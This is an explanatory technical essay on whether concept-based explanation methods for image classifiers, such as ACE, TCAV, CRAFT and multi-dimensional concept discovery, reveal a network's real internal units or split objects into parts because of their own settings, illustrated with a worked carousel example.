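# Whether concept-based explanations of neural networks recover the network's internal structure

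## What a concept-based explanation claims about a network

A concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network responds to in terms such as "wheel" or "striped", whereas older methods pointed at individual pixels. It usually lists concepts, each with an importance score for how much the concept matters to the network's output for a given class. A concept is a property that many inputs share and that the explanation treats as one unit. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) ran such a method on a widely used image classifier. For the class "carousel", it returned lights, poles and seats as separately important concepts, with lights scoring higher than seats.

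That list may be an inventory of the network, with separate detectors for lights, poles and seats whose outputs add up to "carousel". But the network may instead process carousels as a whole, in which case the division into parts comes from the method. Telling these possibilities apart requires some idea of what a network contains and of exactly what the list means as a description of it.

### Layers, activations and directions

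An image classifier turns a grid of pixel values into a score for each class. It does this in stages called layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The vector of numbers a layer produces for an input is called the input's activation at that layer. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for image classifiers, a layer's outputs are arranged in a coarse grid over the image, so each patch also has its own activation.

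A small classifier might have a last layer before the output that holds only two numbers per image patch. The first grows when the patch resembles part of a carousel, and the second grows with brightness. A patch with a string of lights gives (4, 3), a patch with a pole gives (3, 0), and a patch with a seat gives (2, 2). The network adds the first numbers to get a carousel score of 9. Real layers hold hundreds or thousands of numbers per patch, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

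Activations are points in a space, and a direction in that space can mix several of an activation's numbers. The lights patch lies in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is (4, 3) shrunk to length one. Multiplying a patch's entries by the matching entries of a direction and adding the results measures how strongly the patch contains that direction. The lights patch scores 5, the seat 2.8, and the pole 2.4. Most concept methods assume that concepts correspond to directions like this one, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) formulates the hypothesis by splitting a vision model into an encoder, which turns pixels into an activation, and a head, which turns the activation into a class, with concepts as vectors in the space between the two.

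### From scoring pixels to scoring concepts

The older way to explain a classifier is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much the class score would change if that pixel changed. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that knowing where in a picture a network is responding may not tell anyone what it is responding to. For example, a bright patch over the top of a carousel could come from the lights, the roof or the sky behind.

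Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people learn from saliency maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they ran the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have relied on the image, so its accuracy showed approximately whether image or caption mattered more. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated the importance of each. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Kim and colleagues' own concept scores closely matched the results from the pictures without captions. The comparison is slightly uneven because the fifty people weren't asked to read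 the concept scores, but it is still strong evidence against the maps.

### Supplied and discovered concepts

In Kim and colleagues' method, a person supplies the concept. For stripes, the person collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell apart the network's activations for the two groups. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the groups. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough for Kim and colleagues to find that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

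The weakness is that a person has to think of the concepts to test. Ghorbani and colleagues objected that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. In their basketball example, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and few people would have thought to collect examples of jerseys. Of the 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

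Concept discovery finds concepts before anyone names them. The method of Ghorbani and colleagues cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups segments with similar activations and scores each group. A person then looks at a group and names it. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the name "lights" in the carousel case is their own interpretation of a cluster of image segments. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give one definition that covers both supplied and discovered concepts. They define a concept as a function that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A researcher who supplies a concept starts with this function and looks for a way to compute it from the activations, whereas discovery starts with a computation on the activations and takes the resulting function as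 the concept. Because the function is defined on inputs, something can be a concept even if no unit of the network corresponds to it.

### Three claims in one list

A list like the one for the carousel can support three claims, and readers tend to slide from one to the next.

The information claim is that the activations carry information about the concept, so someone with access to them could tell whether a patch shows lights. The dependence claim is that the output depends on the concept, so removing the lights lowers the carousel score. The separateness claim is that the concept is a unit inside the network, which the network can use or lose without also using or losing the other concepts.

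Others have drawn similar distinctions. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, built a test set to study whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses the concept, and how it represents concepts that occur together. In philosophy, Harding (2023) proposed that a network represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property and the network uses that information for its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria and gives a third, that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Neither Harding's criteria nor the standards that Ghorbani and colleagues set for their own concepts require separateness. Ghorbani and colleagues' standards are that concepts should be meaningful to people, look alike across examples, and matter for the prediction. A list of concepts can meet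 all of those standards whether or not the separateness claim is true.

The information claim is the easiest to support, but the usual evidence for it is weaker than it looks. That evidence is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the network's activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", collected horseless pictures that the probe mistook for horses, and then trained a second probe to detect those false alarms, with no horses among its training examples. Across 148 concepts, including "horse", these second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, against 81% for ordinary probes. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from about 83% to 55%, close to chance. A probe for "seats"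 may therefore be responding largely to the places where seats appear, such as fairgrounds.

A layer can also contain information that has no effect on the network's behaviour. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that, in both brains and machines, information that later parts of the system never receive plays no role in behaviour or in explaining it. The claim that a network depends on a concept therefore needs separate evidence, which importance scores are meant to provide.

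Concept importance scores can also mislead. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. One class, "striped triangles", did not depend on colour. When colours and shapes varied freely, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high for this class. In a second version of the data, the only red shapes were triangles, and "red" also scored high. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used redness. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a network that treated red as extra evidence of a triangle might also classify them all correctly. Still, the more likely explanation is that the direction for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle" and so scored high too.

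### One list, two networks

The separateness claim can fail even when the other two hold without any such trickery, as in the small classifier with two numbers per patch. Its activations carry information about the lights. The two numbers sum to 7 for the lights patch and to 3 and 4 for the others, so a threshold on the sum finds the lights. Blanking out that patch lowers the carousel score from 9 to 5, so the output also depends on the lights. An explanation that scores each part by its contribution would give the lights 4, the poles 3 and the seats 2.

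A second imaginary network has three numbers per patch, one for each part. The lights patch gives (4, 0, 0), the pole (0, 3, 0) and the seat (0, 0, 2), and the carousel score is the sum of all the numbers. This network yields the same list with the same scores as the first. The difference between the two networks appears only when we delete the lights direction from every patch, which means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along that direction.

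| Patch | Shared network: activation | Contribution before and after deletion | Separate network: activation | Contribution before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | (4, 3) | 4 → 0 | (4, 0, 0) | 4 → 0 |
| Pole | (3, 0) | 3 → 1.1 | (0, 3, 0) | 3 → 3 |
| Seat | (2, 2) | 2 → −0.2 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 → 2 |

Removing the lights direction from the separate network removes only the lights' contribution. In the shared network, it removes all of the seat's contribution and most of the pole's, because the lights, seat and pole all contribute to a single quantity, "piece of a carousel", and the lights direction largely aligns with that quantity. The direction that the explanation labels "lights" is therefore a mixture of "piece of a carousel" and brightness.

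The lights direction does exist in the shared network, but so does every other direction in the plane, so we learn little about the network from the fact that it exists.

Two numbers per patch is an extreme case. Real layers have far more, but the same thing happens in them when concepts occur together. Carousel seats, for example, rarely appear in photographs without poles, and they often appear with lights. In a third version of their data, Nicolson and colleagues let red and triangle occur only together, and the directions for the two concepts became nearly as similar to each other as repeated estimates of a single concept's direction.

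For one class, Ghorbani and colleagues' method returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores. They left to future work whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the three concepts should be merged.

### What "internal structure" can mean

Testing for a separate unit requires deciding what counts as a unit, usually a single direction in activation space. Some earlier work looked for concepts in individual neurons, which are the directions along which only one number in the activation changes.

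A unit might also be a group of directions. Kůr and colleagues' framework covers methods that give each concept a subspace, meaning several directions and all their mixtures. The concept "lights" might need one direction for colour and another for how the bulbs are strung. A method that can only return single directions would then report two concepts where the network has one, and this error would look the same as finding finer parts of the concept.

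In the most demanding sense, structure means the steps of a computation, each of which produces an intermediate result that later steps use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through a task that compares two faces and two shapes. One intermediate variable records whether the faces show the same expression. Setting that variable to "no" by hand while both faces are smiling makes the final answer wrong in the way the algorithm predicts. Trained networks often match an algorithm of this kind only after some translation, such as a rotation of the activations, so the intermediate result does not have to be in a single neuron. By this standard, the lights are a unit if some internal quantity represents them and later layers compute with it.

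A decomposition can be useful without being the only one possible. Discovery methods typically learn a dictionary, the full set of concept directions for a layer, and rebuild each activation as a weighted mix of them. If z is the activation, D the dictionary matrix and v the weights, then z = Dv. For any invertible matrix R, z = (DR⁻¹)(Rv) also holds, which gives the same activation from a different dictionary and different weights. Methods narrow the choice by adding requirements, for instance that weights may not be negative or that few may be active at once, but these requirements come from the method rather than the network.

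The guarantees that Kůr and colleagues prove show how useful an explanation can be without recovering the network's internal structure. Importance scores of this type describe the network as it runs on rebuilt activations, and that version may differ from the original. The average difference in output is at most the average rebuilding error times a constant, which measures how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a change. Kůr and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, with five ways of decomposing the activations, including principal components, clustering and a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary). The bound held for all five, as the proof guarantees. For the four with linear rebuilding, the scores also added up to the rebuilt network's output, apart from rounding. One network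 can therefore support several quite different lists of concepts, each with valid scores. If the network has a single set of concepts of its own, at most one of these lists can match it. Kůr and colleagues say that what the concepts mean needs separate evaluation.

Two directions can detect a concept almost equally well but have different effects when used to edit an image. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties tend to occur together, and their concept directions overlap. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) retrained such directions with a penalty for overlap until they were almost at right angles. The new directions detected their concepts nearly as well as the old ones. But when the researchers edited images, the old necktie direction could add a moustache as well as a necktie, while the new one added only the necktie.

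The best way to judge the carousel list is to ask first whether the method's procedure or settings would have produced parts anyway. The next questions are whether the network's output depends on how the parts are arranged, and whether anything inside the network joins them into one object. It then makes sense to try the method on networks with known structure and on random networks, and to run it again to see whether it finds the same concepts. The last and hardest test is to intervene on the concepts and check whether the output changes as the list predicts.

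## How automatic concept discovery splits one object into several important concepts

The carousel list came from a method called Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, using 50 training pictures from each of 100 randomly chosen classes. They had to choose how finely to cut the pictures, how many groups to make and what to compare each group with, and most of these choices favour parts over whole objects.

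### Cutting the pictures

ACE cuts each picture into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, which Ghorbani and colleagues meant to capture objects, object parts and textures. Even in the coarsest cut, the average segment covers about 7% of the picture. A carousel that fills the frame won't fit into one segment, and no later step joins segments together, so ACE can't return it as a single concept. Small segments also outnumber large ones, because 80 of each picture's 145 segments come from the finest cut and 15 from the coarsest. The class's 50 pictures yield 7,250 segments in total.

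SLIC segments an image using only its pixels. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) point out in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* that its segments therefore need not correspond to anything the network represents. For example, SLIC will tend to separate a string of bulbs from a dark roof because the bulbs have sharp edges, whether or not the network represents them as a unit.

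ACE then places each segment on a grey background and enlarges it to the size of a full picture, because the network only accepts pictures of one size. The network therefore processes a carousel seat by itself, with no pole or roof nearby. If Inception-V3 computed a quantity that rose only when seats hung from poles under a roof, that quantity would stay low for every segment, and ACE could not find it.

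Enlarging the segments also discards their size. ACE put two car windows into one concept although one was twice as large as the other, which seems right for cars. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) study classifiers that detect faults in factory parts. Ignoring size would be wrong there, because the size of a hole can determine whether it is a defect. They also object that cutting along edges removes the context around them. Their method cuts square patches and fills the frame by repeating each patch, so nothing changes size, but the network still receives pieces rather than whole objects.

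### Grouping the pieces

ACE records each segment's activation at a late layer called "mixed_8". Ghorbani and colleagues judged this layer the best compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones are better at matching objects. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses a different layer, "mixed4c", and makes 10 groups per class by default. Users can change both settings.

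Ghorbani and colleagues used an algorithm called K-means to sort the segments into 25 groups. It places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its segments, and repeats the last two steps. It returns 25 groups however many kinds of carousel piece the network distinguishes. They also tried an algorithm that sets the number of groups itself. It typically produced between 30 and 70 groups, which they then merged, but K-means gave better results.

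K-means also tends to overlook what segments share, because it uses only the distances between activations, and adding the same vector to two points leaves the distance between them unchanged. If every segment of a carousel raises a shared quantity, "piece of a carousel", by the same amount, that quantity cancels out of every distance. K-means then groups the segments by how they differ, such as in brightness or shape. In a real network the shared response would vary somewhat between segments, but the more uniform it is, the less it affects the grouping. Since ACE only compares segments from pictures of one class, it is poorly suited to finding what they have in common.

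Next, ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments. This is meant to remove odd pieces that would confuse a reader, but it also makes the groups look more distinct than they were. If the activations changed gradually from bare bulbs through gilded trim to painted wood, a reader might see three separate groups and none of the pieces in between.

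Finally, ACE drops groups that aren't typical of the class. It keeps a group if its segments come from more than half of the 50 pictures, if it has more than 100 segments, or if it has more than 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the pictures. These counts must refer to the groups before trimming. The rule removes accidental groups, such as a patch of grass that appears in a single picture of a police van. It would probably also remove "whole carousel" if only a few of the pictures showed a carousel small enough to fit into one segment.

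### Finding parts without cutting

Clustering also finds parts in uncut images, so the cutting does not explain all of the splitting. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) fed uncut pictures of six kinds of vehicle into VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. They took the activation at each position in a layer's grid, clustered these activations with a version of K-means, and merged nearly identical clusters. This left between 176 and 257 clusters for each kind of vehicle, many of which plainly showed parts such as wheels and windows.

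To test how well the clusters matched parts, Wang and colleagues had people mark the parts in about 10,000 pictures, using 35 kinds of part for cars. The best cluster for each car part detected it with an average precision of 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for the best single neuron. This is decent evidence that the activations contain information about parts, and it suggests that the information is spread over many neurons.

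However, the clusters grouped patches by appearance, which only sometimes coincided with what a person would call a part. Excluding clusters that had picked up background, such as sky behind aeroplanes or track under trains, most matched between one and four marked parts. When a cluster matched several parts, it was usually because they looked alike. For example, one cluster responded to both the side windows and the front window of a car. A single part also often had several clusters, typically for different, overlapping regions of it. There were about five times as many car clusters as marked car parts.

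The results also did not show a correct number of clusters. Increasing the number from 64 to 512 slowly raised the average precision for seven marked points on cars from 0.40 to 0.48. The choice of layer affected how well the clusters captured different parts. In a later layer, where each grid position covers more of the picture, the best cluster for windscreens improved from 0.51 to 0.61, while the best one for wheels fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Although this method does not cut up the image, it also starts from pieces, because each activation it clusters describes a patch.

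Newer methods replace SLIC or do without it, but they still return parts. Vielhaben and colleagues cluster grid positions as Wang and colleagues did, but allow each concept to occupy several directions. For basketball pictures, they found shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor or wall of the gym. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines things in pictures. The number of clusters for a class depends on the average number of segments that model finds per picture, so the number of concepts attributed to the network being explained depends partly on a second network. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), this approach can pick out object parts and backgrounds but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes of an object.

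### Scoring each group

ACE scores its groups with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues developed for concepts supplied by people. TCAV finds a concept direction from the segments in a group in the same way as it would from photographs collected by a person.

It then asks, for each picture of the class, whether the class score would rise if the picture's activation moved slightly in the concept's direction. To calculate this, TCAV takes the gradient, a vector saying how fast the class score changes with each number in the activation, and multiplies it entry by entry with the concept direction. The sum of these products is the picture's sensitivity to the concept:

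S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for picture x, h turns an activation into the class score, ∇h is the gradient of h, and v is the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is above zero. If carousel lights have a TCAV score of 0.9, moving the activation slightly in the lights direction would raise the carousel class score for 90% of carousel pictures.

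TCAV counts only the sign of a concept's effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect in every picture gets a perfect score. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the size of the effect. *Best of both worlds* (2021) gives an example of the problem, using a classifier that sorts pictures of red or green bars by whether the bars are horizontal or vertical, a task in which colour is irrelevant. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers.

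TCAV has a safeguard against meaningless directions. Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its average score differs reliably from 0.5. This removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer. But the safeguard only catches directions whose scores are unstable, so a direction that always points towards "piece of a carousel" will pass however many times someone retrains it.

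A concept's score also depends on the layer where it is measured. Nicolson and colleagues tested how the concept "striped" influenced a network's tiger and leopard classes at several layers. Their classifiers could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. At the second-to-last of these layers, stripes had a clear positive influence on both classes, but at earlier layers they appeared to make no difference. Ghorbani and colleagues scored their concepts at the "mixed_8" layer.

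### How one shared component makes every part important

An example with invented numbers shows how several parts can all score as important when the network hardly distinguishes between them. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first measures "piece of a carousel", and the second measures some difference in appearance between the pieces. For every carousel picture the gradient is (1, 0.2), so the carousel score depends mostly on the first number. TCAV finds the directions in the table and takes the dot product of each with the gradient. For the lights, that gives 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.98.

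| Concept | Direction | Sensitivity | Sensitivity without the shared first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Poles | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Seats | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |

All three sensitivities are positive, so each concept gets a TCAV score of 100%. Without the first component, the lights keep less than a tenth of their effect, the poles count slightly against "carousel", and the seats have no effect. The lights would still have a TCAV score of 100%, because their sensitivity, 0.08, is positive.

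The earlier network with a separate number for each part has a gradient of (1, 1, 1), so its sensitivities are all 1 and its TCAV scores are again all 100%. Separate TCAV scores therefore do not show that a network has a separate unit for each part.

The directions that ACE finds probably share a component, because each comes from comparing one group with random images. The direction for carousel lights can include anything that distinguishes them from those images, including the fact that they come from a carousel, which also distinguishes the poles and the seats. Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison images could substantially change what a direction meant in a skin cancer classifier. ACE's grouping step tends to ignore what the pieces share and split them by their differences, but its scoring step brings the shared component back into every group's direction. ACE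 could therefore list several parts as important even if the network only recognised "piece of a carousel".

That does not show that Inception-V3 is such a network, and TCAV can filter out some things that only accompany an object. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that it wasn't important for the class, whereas the word "Police" was. Separating the van's parts from each other is harder, because each part is evidence of a van.

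### Attempts to take the shared part out

Kim and colleagues knew that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, have overlapping directions, and they proposed comparing such concepts with each other instead of with random images. In the two-number example, the direction from seats to lights is roughly (0.9, 0.4) − (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0.4), and its sensitivity is −0.02, so changing seats into lights would hardly affect the carousel score. The sensitivity is almost the same in the network with three separate detectors, since (1, 0, −1) multiplied by (1, 1, 1) is 0. These comparisons can show which of two concepts matters more, but not whether the network represents them separately.

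Erogullari and colleagues remove the overlap directly, using the penalty that stopped their necktie direction from adding moustaches. Training balances this penalty against how well each direction fits its concept, and they warn that too strong a penalty would probably produce perpendicular but meaningless directions. Their method also assumes a layer with many more dimensions than concepts, which makes perpendicular directions easy to find. Finding them is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses them separately.

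Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) redefine importance in the most recent approach, *ICON decomposition*. They measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label. When several concepts explain the same variation, the method credits the strongest. They tested it on artificial pictures with 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the network's activations. Some of the other concepts were correlated with one of those 15. When that correlation was raised to 0.6, ordinary probes gave these irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance as at 0, while the new method gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

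Rane and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier for skin cancer. They pasted a microscope lens into some of the test pictures, mostly ones showing melanoma. No training picture contained the lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. A probe still assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, while the new method assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. In a related test with a pasted timestamp, scores based on the kind of direction Kim and colleagues use ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the set of test pictures.

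This is good evidence that scoring concepts one at a time credits concepts that the network doesn't use. It is weaker evidence about the parts of a single object. Applied to the carousel, the rule would assign the shared component to whichever entry explained it best, quite possibly the class label "carousel" itself. The list of important parts might shrink, but that would be because of how the rule assigns credit. The method also needs pictures with every concept labelled, which automatic discovery is supposed to make unnecessary.

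### What the tests of ACE support

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on people and on the network. In the first test, about 30 people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. ACE's groups evidently look coherent, and since ACE formed them from activations, this gives some support to the information claim, that the activations carry information about these concepts. The support would be stronger if ACE hadn't already discarded the segments that fitted least well.

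In a second test, 30 participants saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and they chose the real concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so they disagreed about whether the same segments showed a whole or a part. The test measures how well people agree on a name and does not involve the network.

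The third test did involve the network's output. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new pictures from the same 100 classes, cut them into segments and assigned each segment to its most similar concept. Then they added or removed concepts in order of importance and, for comparison, in random order and in reverse order of importance. Adding the five most important concepts was enough to reach about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right.

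These results support the dependence claim for the top five concepts taken together, but they neither support nor weaken the separateness claim. Removing the lights, poles and seats from a picture removes most of the carousel, so a network that recognised carousels only as wholes would also fail. Adding the concepts back rebuilds much of the object, and it also restores their arrangement if the segments return to their old positions. Ghorbani and colleagues deliberately broke up the arrangement only in the stitched-image test, where they scattered segments at random over a blank image.

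### Carousels, jerseys and oceans

The lights' higher TCAV score means that a step in the lights direction would raise the network's carousel score in a larger share of pictures than a step in the seats direction would. Ghorbani and colleagues take this to mean that the lights matter more than the seats, but the lights might still contribute less in each picture. If the two directions overlap, part of both TCAV scores comes from whatever the lights and seats have in common.

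The training pictures may also have given the network little reason to separate some of these parts. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained networks to report which of six shapes appeared in a picture. In one training set, a ring and a many-sided ball always occurred together. On test pictures where the two shapes occurred independently, accuracy was 99.5% for the ring but only 43.1% for the ball. The networks had apparently learned to detect the ring and report a ball whenever they found a ring, even though the training labels named both shapes.

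Inception-V3's only training labels were class names, so nothing directly trained it to detect seats and poles separately. But Heidemann and colleagues found that with all the training data, accuracy for the ball fell only once the correlation reached about 0.9. Poles also appear in many pictures without carousels, so a separate pole detector may help a network that has to recognise 1,000 classes. A single merged unit is therefore plausible for carousels, but far from proven.

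For the basketball class, jerseys scored higher than the ball. Vielhaben and colleagues also found shirts among their basketball concepts, in a different network and without segmenting images, so the jersey concept is unlikely to be an artifact of SLIC. Even if the network has no jersey unit, the finding is useful as long as the classifier depends on jerseys, because the classifier may then fail on a basketball without players. This is easy to check with photographs.

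The wavy, calm and shiny oceans are harder to interpret, because K-means could produce the split without any contribution from the network's later layers. K-means places its centres to keep distances within groups small, so it tends to use several centres where segments are plentiful and varied. Pictures full of water supply many varied segments of water. If the class depended on water in general, all three groups would then score about equally high.

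Limiting each concept to one direction can add to the splitting. Vielhaben and colleagues compared their method, which allows several directions per concept, with principal component analysis, which finds the single directions along which activations vary most. For basketball pictures, principal component analysis split colourful shirts across several directions and missed the ball entirely, while their method kept the shirts together. If the same is true of the ocean, the three concepts belong to one region of activation space, and waves and shine are variations within it.

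Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the settings for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. This would probably remove some duplicates, but it would fit the number of concepts to what people see in the images, and Inception-V3 might still respond differently to calm and wavy water.

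## How a method's settings decide whether it finds parts or wholes

Later discovery methods drop many of ACE's steps, but they still have settings that affect how large a concept can be. They all use dictionary learning, which rebuilds each activation z from concept directions d with weights v:

z ≈ v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₖdₖ

The methods place different constraints on the directions and weights, and these constraints can determine whether the result looks like a list of parts or a list of wholes.

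### Clusters and perpendicular directions

K-means, the clustering algorithm in ACE, assigns each activation to only one concept. It replaces the activation with the centre of its group, so one concept has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. A patch that shows a bulb on a pole can't count as both "lights" and "pole". It joins the nearer group, or forms a new group with similar patches if there are enough centres. The number of centres therefore determines how broad the concepts are. One centre puts every patch of a carousel in the same concept, while hundreds may separate gilded poles from painted ones.

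Principal component analysis lets an activation contain several concepts, in positive or negative amounts, but requires all directions to be perpendicular. Suppose two carousel patches have the activations (4, 1) and (1, 4). Applying the method to these raw numbers gives the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first patch has weights of 2.5 and 1.5 on these directions, and the second has 2.5 and −1.5. The first direction represents what the patches share and the second represents how they differ, so neither concept is a part of the carousel.

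### Adding without subtracting

Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in both the directions and the weights, which rules out (1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are still allowed, and they give the first patch weights of 4 and 1 and the second patch weights of 1 and 4. This constraint tends to favour parts. A direction for the whole carousel is of little use for rebuilding a patch that shows only lights, because no other direction can subtract the poles and seats.

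It does not determine the answer, though, because the directions (4, 1) and (1, 4) also rebuild both patches exactly, with one active concept per patch. Fel, Picard and colleagues base the discovery method in *CRAFT* on this kind of factorisation and acknowledge that its solution is generally not unique.

CRAFT takes pictures that the network assigns to a class, cuts out random crops and enlarges each one to full size. Many networks already see crops during training, so these should cause fewer artefacts than ACE's grey backgrounds. It then averages each crop's activations into one vector and solves

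minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

where A has one row for each crop, W contains the concept directions and U contains the weights. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The size of the crops probably matters here, because averaging mixes everything in a crop. If most crops of a carousel contained both lights and poles in similar amounts, one direction could cover both.

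To score concepts, CRAFT multiplies their weights by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how the class score varies. A concept's importance, called its total Sobol index, is the average share of this variation that remains when all the other concepts stay fixed. The index includes the concept's interactions with the others, so a high index for "lights" could mean that lights matter by themselves or only together with poles.

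Fel and colleagues also split concepts on purpose. They argue that concepts blend together towards the end of a classifier, because its last layers have to bring all the pictures of a class together. When a concept is hard to understand, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise those crops' activations at an earlier layer. They call the results sub-concepts.

They tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants saw five crops from one class and picked the one that came from a different concept. Experts were right 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance. Laypeople improved from 61% to 67%, which was only just statistically significant. In another test, participants in both groups matched a crop with its sub-concept rather than the broader concept about three quarters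 of the time. This result is weak because a crop will usually look more like a small group of similar pictures than like a large mixed one.

Finding sub-concepts in an earlier layer also does not show that a later layer represents them separately. A network could have separate detectors for lights and poles in a middle layer and combine them into "carousel" near the output, in which case a list of parts would describe the middle layer correctly but not the later one.

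Such lists can still help people. In another experiment, participants learned to predict how a classifier would label pictures of huskies and wolves. Those who saw CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those who saw none, compared with 1.15 times for ACE. But when the classifier distinguished two species of fox, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were only 0.87 times as accurate as those who saw none.

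### Concepts with several directions

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, represent each concept as a subspace instead of a single direction. They use sparse subspace clustering, which reconstructs each patch's activation from as few other patches' activations as possible. The method groups patches that help reconstruct each other, then uses principal component analysis to find each group's main directions. Because one concept can include many variations, the method favours larger units than methods that use single directions.

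They compared several constraints on a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure. At the last layer before the output, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. They added concepts until the concepts' directions accounted for half the squared length of the class's weight vector. The table shows averages over ten ImageNet classes, except in the last column, which shows the result for one picture of a golden retriever.

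| Method | Concepts needed | Directions per concept | Concepts that clearly mattered for the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 3 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 4 |
| Sparse subspace clustering, made perpendicular | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1 |
| Principal component analysis | 146.7 | 1 | 1 |

The two rows for subspace clustering start from the same concepts. For the perpendicular version, Vielhaben and colleagues rotated each subspace in turn until it was at right angles to those before it. Only the unrotated version separated the dog's head from its fur.

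A likely reason is that head and fur share a component, as the parts of the carousel did in the earlier two-number example. Making the lights perpendicular to the seats there would remove most of the lights' effect on the carousel score. The concept that comes first keeps the shared component and looks like the whole object.

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the perpendicular versions describe the network less faithfully. They removed concepts from pictures in order of importance and looked for a steep fall in accuracy, but they did not count falls caused by removing a single concept that covered the whole object. They argue that people would learn no more from such a concept than from an ordinary heatmap. That is a fair point about usefulness, but as a test of internal structure, it assumes that the network represents objects in parts. A method that correctly found a single "dog" unit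 would fail the test.

The network also affects the result. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts covered 89% of the class weights in an ordinary ResNet-50, but five covered only 49% in the one with improved training. The method, settings and network design were the same, so the gap must come from training. Comparing two networks under identical settings can therefore be more informative than counting the concepts in one.

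The input pieces also influence what methods that use subspaces find. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* uses MCD's subspaces, but it again favours parts because it starts from the finest segmentation available for each picture and keeps every segment that covers at least 1% of the picture.

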